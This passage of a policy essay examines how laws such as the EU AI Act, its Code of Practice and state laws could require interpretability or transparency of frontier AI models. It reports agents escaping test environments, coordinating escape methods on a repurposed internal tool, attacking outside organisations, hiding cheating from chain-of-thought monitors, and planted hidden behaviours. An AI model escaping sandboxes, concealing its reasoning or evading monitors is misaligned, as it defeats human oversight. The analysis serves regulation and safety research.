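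In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better than others. This is strong evidence against the ordinary evaluations but weak evidence about A1, because hardly any A1 products existed. The countries in the scheme eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit and moved to narrow lists of features with tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

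The Orange Book may have done more good through the people who worked with it than through its evaluations. One veteran who replied to Faigin calls the evaluations a failure but credits the NSA's teams, and engineers who later changed employers, with spreading knowledge of security through the industry. Access controls and records of users' actions became standard, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them without the Orange Book.

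### When a government can stand in for private buyers

A credible evaluator measured the security of these computers and published the results, but few customers bought the most secure products, so buyers' ignorance was not the only obstacle. The rated products were expensive and often outdated, which makes it hard to tell how much buyers valued security itself. Incentives inside the government may also have mattered, because a leak may harm a different agency from the one that bought the computer.

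The NSA's secure telephone, the STU-III, shows that government demand can lead vendors to build secure products. The agency involved vendors in the design from the start. Five competed to produce designs, and three developed products. Going from contract to product took less than three years, though many years of research came first. The price of secure voice and data communications fell from more than $10,000 per unit to about $2,000.

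A secure telephone is useless unless the person at the other end has one too, so in 1990 the Department of Defense bought several thousand, mostly to lend to its contractors. This created enough users to make buying another secure telephone worthwhile.

The telephone makers had contracts, while the vendors of secure computers had only a free evaluation and a forecast of future demand. The secure telephone was also a better candidate because it did one job and its users did not have to change how they worked. The government could buy a large share of secure telephones but only a small share of computers. By that measure, it would have more influence over AI systems that sort benefit claims, which it buys itself, than over loan-scoring models, which banks buy.

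## Laws for the most capable AI models

Only a few companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, so legislators can regulate them directly instead of relying on government purchasing. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this. On its page about the AI Act, the European Commission justifies the law partly by saying that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. But none of these laws sets a level of interpretability that the models must reach.

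### What developers have to do

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the high-risk systems that companies build with them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.

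Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm to the public that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

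Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. Those that don't follow it must satisfy the Commission another way. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led work on that part of the Code wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

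California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law also protects employees who report violations. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state law.

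The table sorts the main duties.

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of requirement | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the training content | EU | Disclosure | The summary |
| Test the model and document the results | EU | Process | Records, or a repeat of the tests |
| Mitigate systemic risks | EU | Property, no level stated | Whether the safeguards withstand attack |
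| Protect the model from attack | EU | Property, no level stated | The defences, by trying to break in |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California, New York | Disclosure and process | The framework, and conduct compared with it |
| Report serious incidents | EU, California, New York | Disclosure | Reports, if the incident becomes known |
| Commission a yearly audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Process | The audit report |

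California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which an inspector could test, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the later SB 53 left out that requirement, along with annual outside audits and safety procedures before training.

### What the European Code requires about a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. The Code's safety and security chapter mentions both, though it never uses the word "interpretability". The table shows how strongly each provision binds companies that sign the Code.

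| Provision | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, on access | Free access for independent evaluators to the chains of thought of the most capable version on sale | Firm, if the model has them, with an exception for models no riskier than one already judged safe |
| Appendix 3.4 | Access for evaluation teams to activations, chains of thought and other technical details | Firm, but only "as appropriate" |
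| Measure 7.5 | Telling the AI Office about changes that affect risk management | Firm, with less legible reasoning as an example |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability as a possible source of risk | A factor for identifying risks |
| Measure 3.5, on monitoring | Watching hidden chains of thought after release | An example that companies must take into account |
| Measure 5.1 | Making reasoning transparent, and removing training data that could make it misleading | Examples only |
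| Glossary, "internal validity" | Using legible reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" | One of many ways to show that a test is sound |

The Code's duties to give access are stricter than they look, because its glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required and "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. An evaluator who needs activations to test whether a model is hiding something therefore has a strong claim to them, although the duties don't entitle her to a model whose activations she can understand.

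A company could release a model whose chain of thought is gibberish, but it would have to let evaluators see the chain of thought, tell the AI Office that the reasoning had become less legible, and justify its view that the risks were still acceptable. The Code requires measurable risk levels for the main dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, but the company chooses the levels.

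The Code is much more specific about computer security. It calls for encryption of at least 256 bits when a company moves or stores an unreleased model, and for a check at least every six months on who can use the model's parameters. A company may use other measures only if they achieve the same objective. The drafters could set a number for encryption because engineers agree on how to measure its strength.

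The Code's examples may still influence what companies write. One developer's framework, included in a November 2025 comparison by the research organisation METR, lists "chain-of-thought transparency", filtering training data and releasing a model in stages among its safety measures, and the Code lists all three. An auditor would need to know what the developer did to make its model's reasoning transparent before crediting it with that measure.

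### What the Commission can check

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance if the provider's information is not enough. The provider must give the office access or face a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the source code, the model's weights, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which should help keep the tests secret.

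This makes the AI Act unusually strong on verifiability. An evaluator could repeat a company's tests, try to get around its safeguards, or check whether the reasoning shown to customers matches what the model wrote. Most duties on high-risk systems depend instead on the provider's own assessment.

Documents alone would reveal less. The Code requires a company to send the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a model cheats in 2% of its answers, five samples have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including an example, while 150 samples would have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples under the Code, but its staff must think to ask and have time to read them.

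Companies can also skip the normally required testing by independent evaluators if the model is similar to one they have already judged safe, or if a genuine search finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Article 93 allows the European Commission to request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence, before it formally opens proceedings. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade group for technology companies, objected that the Act gives no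 such emergency power over models and that the draft did not let providers be heard first. The Commission kept the power, so a court may have to decide whether it is lawful.

None of these powers creates a standard where the Act lacks one. If evaluators cannot tell why a model refuses some requests and accepts others, that alone does not mean the provider has broken the Act. The evaluators would have to show that the model's opacity left a systemic risk without adequate mitigation.

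### The summer break-ins and the research exemption

The Commission's first major investigation may depend on whether the Act covers testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about safety, security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under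 human direction’*, which cites Euronews.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious defence. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

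One possible reply comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. This argument would apply more clearly to a model that employees already use to write code than to one that escaped from a test. Another is that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from "development". Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

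The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The incident involved Hugging Face's computers, but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan such a trial. The exemption's wording therefore favours the companies for tests of unreleased models. The Commission's case would be stronger if a model involved was already on sale, or if poor risk assessment also affected the companies' released models. The Code commits signatories to managing risk throughout development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes.

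California's law goes further here, because large developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Küsters proposes a dedicated channel for reporting incidents that occur before a model's release, and points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones.

Even for released models, some worrying behaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki but stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. OpenAI reported the incident, although it is unclear which duty, if any, required it to.

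### How well companies comply with disclosure duties

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is the most systematic measure of what developers disclose. Its December 2025 edition rated 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items, such as what data they trained on and how they tested for risks. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

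Stricter criteria in the 2025 edition may explain part of the fall. The index also covers much more than the law requires, and it appeared before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could impose fines. It therefore shows how little many companies disclosed voluntarily, and a later edition could show whether enforcement has changed this. The gap between IBM and xAI suggests that low scores are often a choice, since IBM disclosed much more while using the same technology.

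SB 53 lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with the framework it publishes. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards because the model was so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

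Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct against. But a developer that writes its own rules can make them vague or relax them before the next release. Illinois's auditors will face the same problem if they mainly check whether a developer followed its framework.

New York City's Local Law 144, an older disclosure law, leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees for promotion, must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify the people they screen. The law covers only tools that substantially help or replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its recruiters still have enough discretion and publish nothing.

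*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers broke the law, because outsiders could not tell which ones used a tool the law covered.

The city's enforcement agency did little to find out. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The state comptroller's 2025 audit also found that the city's telephone helpline misdirected three-quarters of test calls about the law. Applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain in any case.

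This problem should be smaller for the most capable models. A regulator can keep a list of the few companies that build them, and a model with millions of users is hard to hide. Models used only inside a company are more like the hiring tools, because outsiders may not know they exist.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Legislators could reasonably require disclosure now and leave interpretability requirements for later. They don't yet know which methods work, and a law that prescribed one could divert researchers from something better. Published frameworks and test results also let outsiders compare companies and give legislators evidence for stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took roughly this position in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The essay called for much more interpretability research but recommended that governments require companies to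 disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, rather than require them to use it. Anthropic has an interest in the question because it would have to comply with any mandate, though it also had a lead in the research and might have gained from a strict one.

Critics doubt that disclosure is enough when the potential harm is catastrophic. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raises this question and calls SB 53 foundational but limited. A hospital that reads about a bad sepsis model can buy another one, but a member of the public cannot opt out of a cyberattack. Küsters also objects that almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in depends on two companies' willingness to describe it.

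Disclosure also helps only if it includes the right facts. A company can publish a long framework without stating how often its monitors miss misconduct. Legislators who want evidence for a future interpretability rule would therefore have to ask for relevant measurements, such as how often investigators with full access to a model found a problem that testers had hidden in it.

### What interpretability methods can establish

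Researchers can trace how a model reaches some of its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a post-hoc explanation because changing the supposed cause changed the result. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

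The same study showed that a model can be wrong about how it reached an answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one. Internally, it had used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit.

Access to internals and training data can help investigators find hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with it failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show that studying the internals alone would have been enough.

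Newer methods may raise the success rate, but finding a problem is different from showing that none exists. An investigator who identifies the mechanism behind one lie has not ruled out a different mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances. To prove that no such mechanism exists, she would need a mathematical definition of deception that covers every conversation and a way to check the model against it.

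Chains of thought are easier to use because anyone can read them. However, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A regulator who read the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

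The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different weakness. According to Küsters, some of the agents apparently recognised in their reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. They had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared ways to escape their test environments. OpenAI removed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring missed this activity, which an unrelated outage brought to light about two months later.

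Küsters attributes the failure to the huge number of records. Suppose a company's agents produce a million chains of thought, of which 100 describe an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other records would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Staff would check about 112 alarms for each attack they found. A law requiring readable reasoning would not have solved this, because the reasoning was already readable.

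### Could a law set a pass mark?

A rule that "developers must understand their models" would be impossible to enforce, because nobody can say how much understanding is enough. A regulator could instead test whether a developer's team can find known problems. It might make 20 copies of a model, train a different hidden behaviour into each, and ask the team to identify the behaviours. One copy might insert a security flaw whenever a customer mentions a certain company. The regulator could fail a developer whose team found too few of the behaviours.

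The result would be imprecise. A team that found 16 of the 20 would have a measured detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Even if it found all 20, its true rate could be as low as 83%. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such behaviours, the team would have to find 59 out of 59. Training that many altered copies of a very large model would be expensive, though perhaps not compared with the cost of building the original.

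A bigger problem is that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. The regulator would be testing the investigators and their tools, much as planted loan errors test the officer and her screen. A good score would be a reason to trust the team's report on the real model, but the team could still have missed something.

To test readable reasoning, the regulator could repeat the experiment with hints and require a model to mention, say, 95% of the hints that changed its answer. Developers would then have a strong incentive to train models to pass. But a model trained to mention hints in exam questions may still omit other influences on its answers, such as a tendency to please the user.

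Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning can teach it to hide misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A legal test that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could have the same effect, and the regulator would lose a source of evidence.

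Regulators could reduce this risk by scoring whether a monitor catches actual misconduct rather than how open the reasoning looks. They would also need fresh, secret test questions. The Commission's power to switch off a provider's logs would help keep the questions secret, since the provider could not easily collect them and train on them. The provider might still learn the general type of question and choose whichever version of its model scored best.

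A law could instead prescribe a model's design. A language model with 100 layers can perform at most about 100 steps in sequence before it writes the next fragment of text, so it has to write out any longer chain of reasoning. Some experimental models avoid this by passing numbers from one round of reasoning to the next. A law could forbid that method for the most capable models, and an inspector with the source code could check compliance. The law could also forbid developers from penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, although an inspector would need the training records to check this.

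These two rules would preserve the conditions that make reasoning useful to a monitor, but they would not ensure that the text reflects the model's actual reasoning or that anyone reads it. They could also become burdensome if reasoning in numbers turned out to be much more efficient, and they would tempt developers to use the forbidden method in internal models that the law might not cover.

### Would a deadline help?

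Legislators could set a future date by which developers must pass a test that none can pass today, as Congress did for car exhaust in 1970. AI regulators have some of the leverage this requires. There are few developers, they have plenty of money for research, and the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market, just as Canada's nuclear regulator withheld the Darlington power plant's licence.

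But exhaust was measurable. Without an agreed way to measure interpretability, a deadline for it would mostly start an argument about what counts as success. Developers would know more about the subject than the regulator, and they would have good reason to propose the test that their existing methods passed most easily.

A deadline for a test with planted behaviours is more plausible. The regulator could first require developers to run the test and publish the detection rate, then set a minimum rate once it knew what good teams achieve. This would reward progress without prescribing a method. Independent evaluators should choose the hidden behaviours, because a developer that planted its own could make them easy to find.

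The threat to block a model also has to be credible. Hospitals, banks and software companies build on these models, so a ban would disrupt customers who did nothing wrong, as CCIA Europe pointed out about the emergency powers. AI developers would ask for an extension like the one carmakers got, and an authority without independent measurements could not tell whether they needed it.
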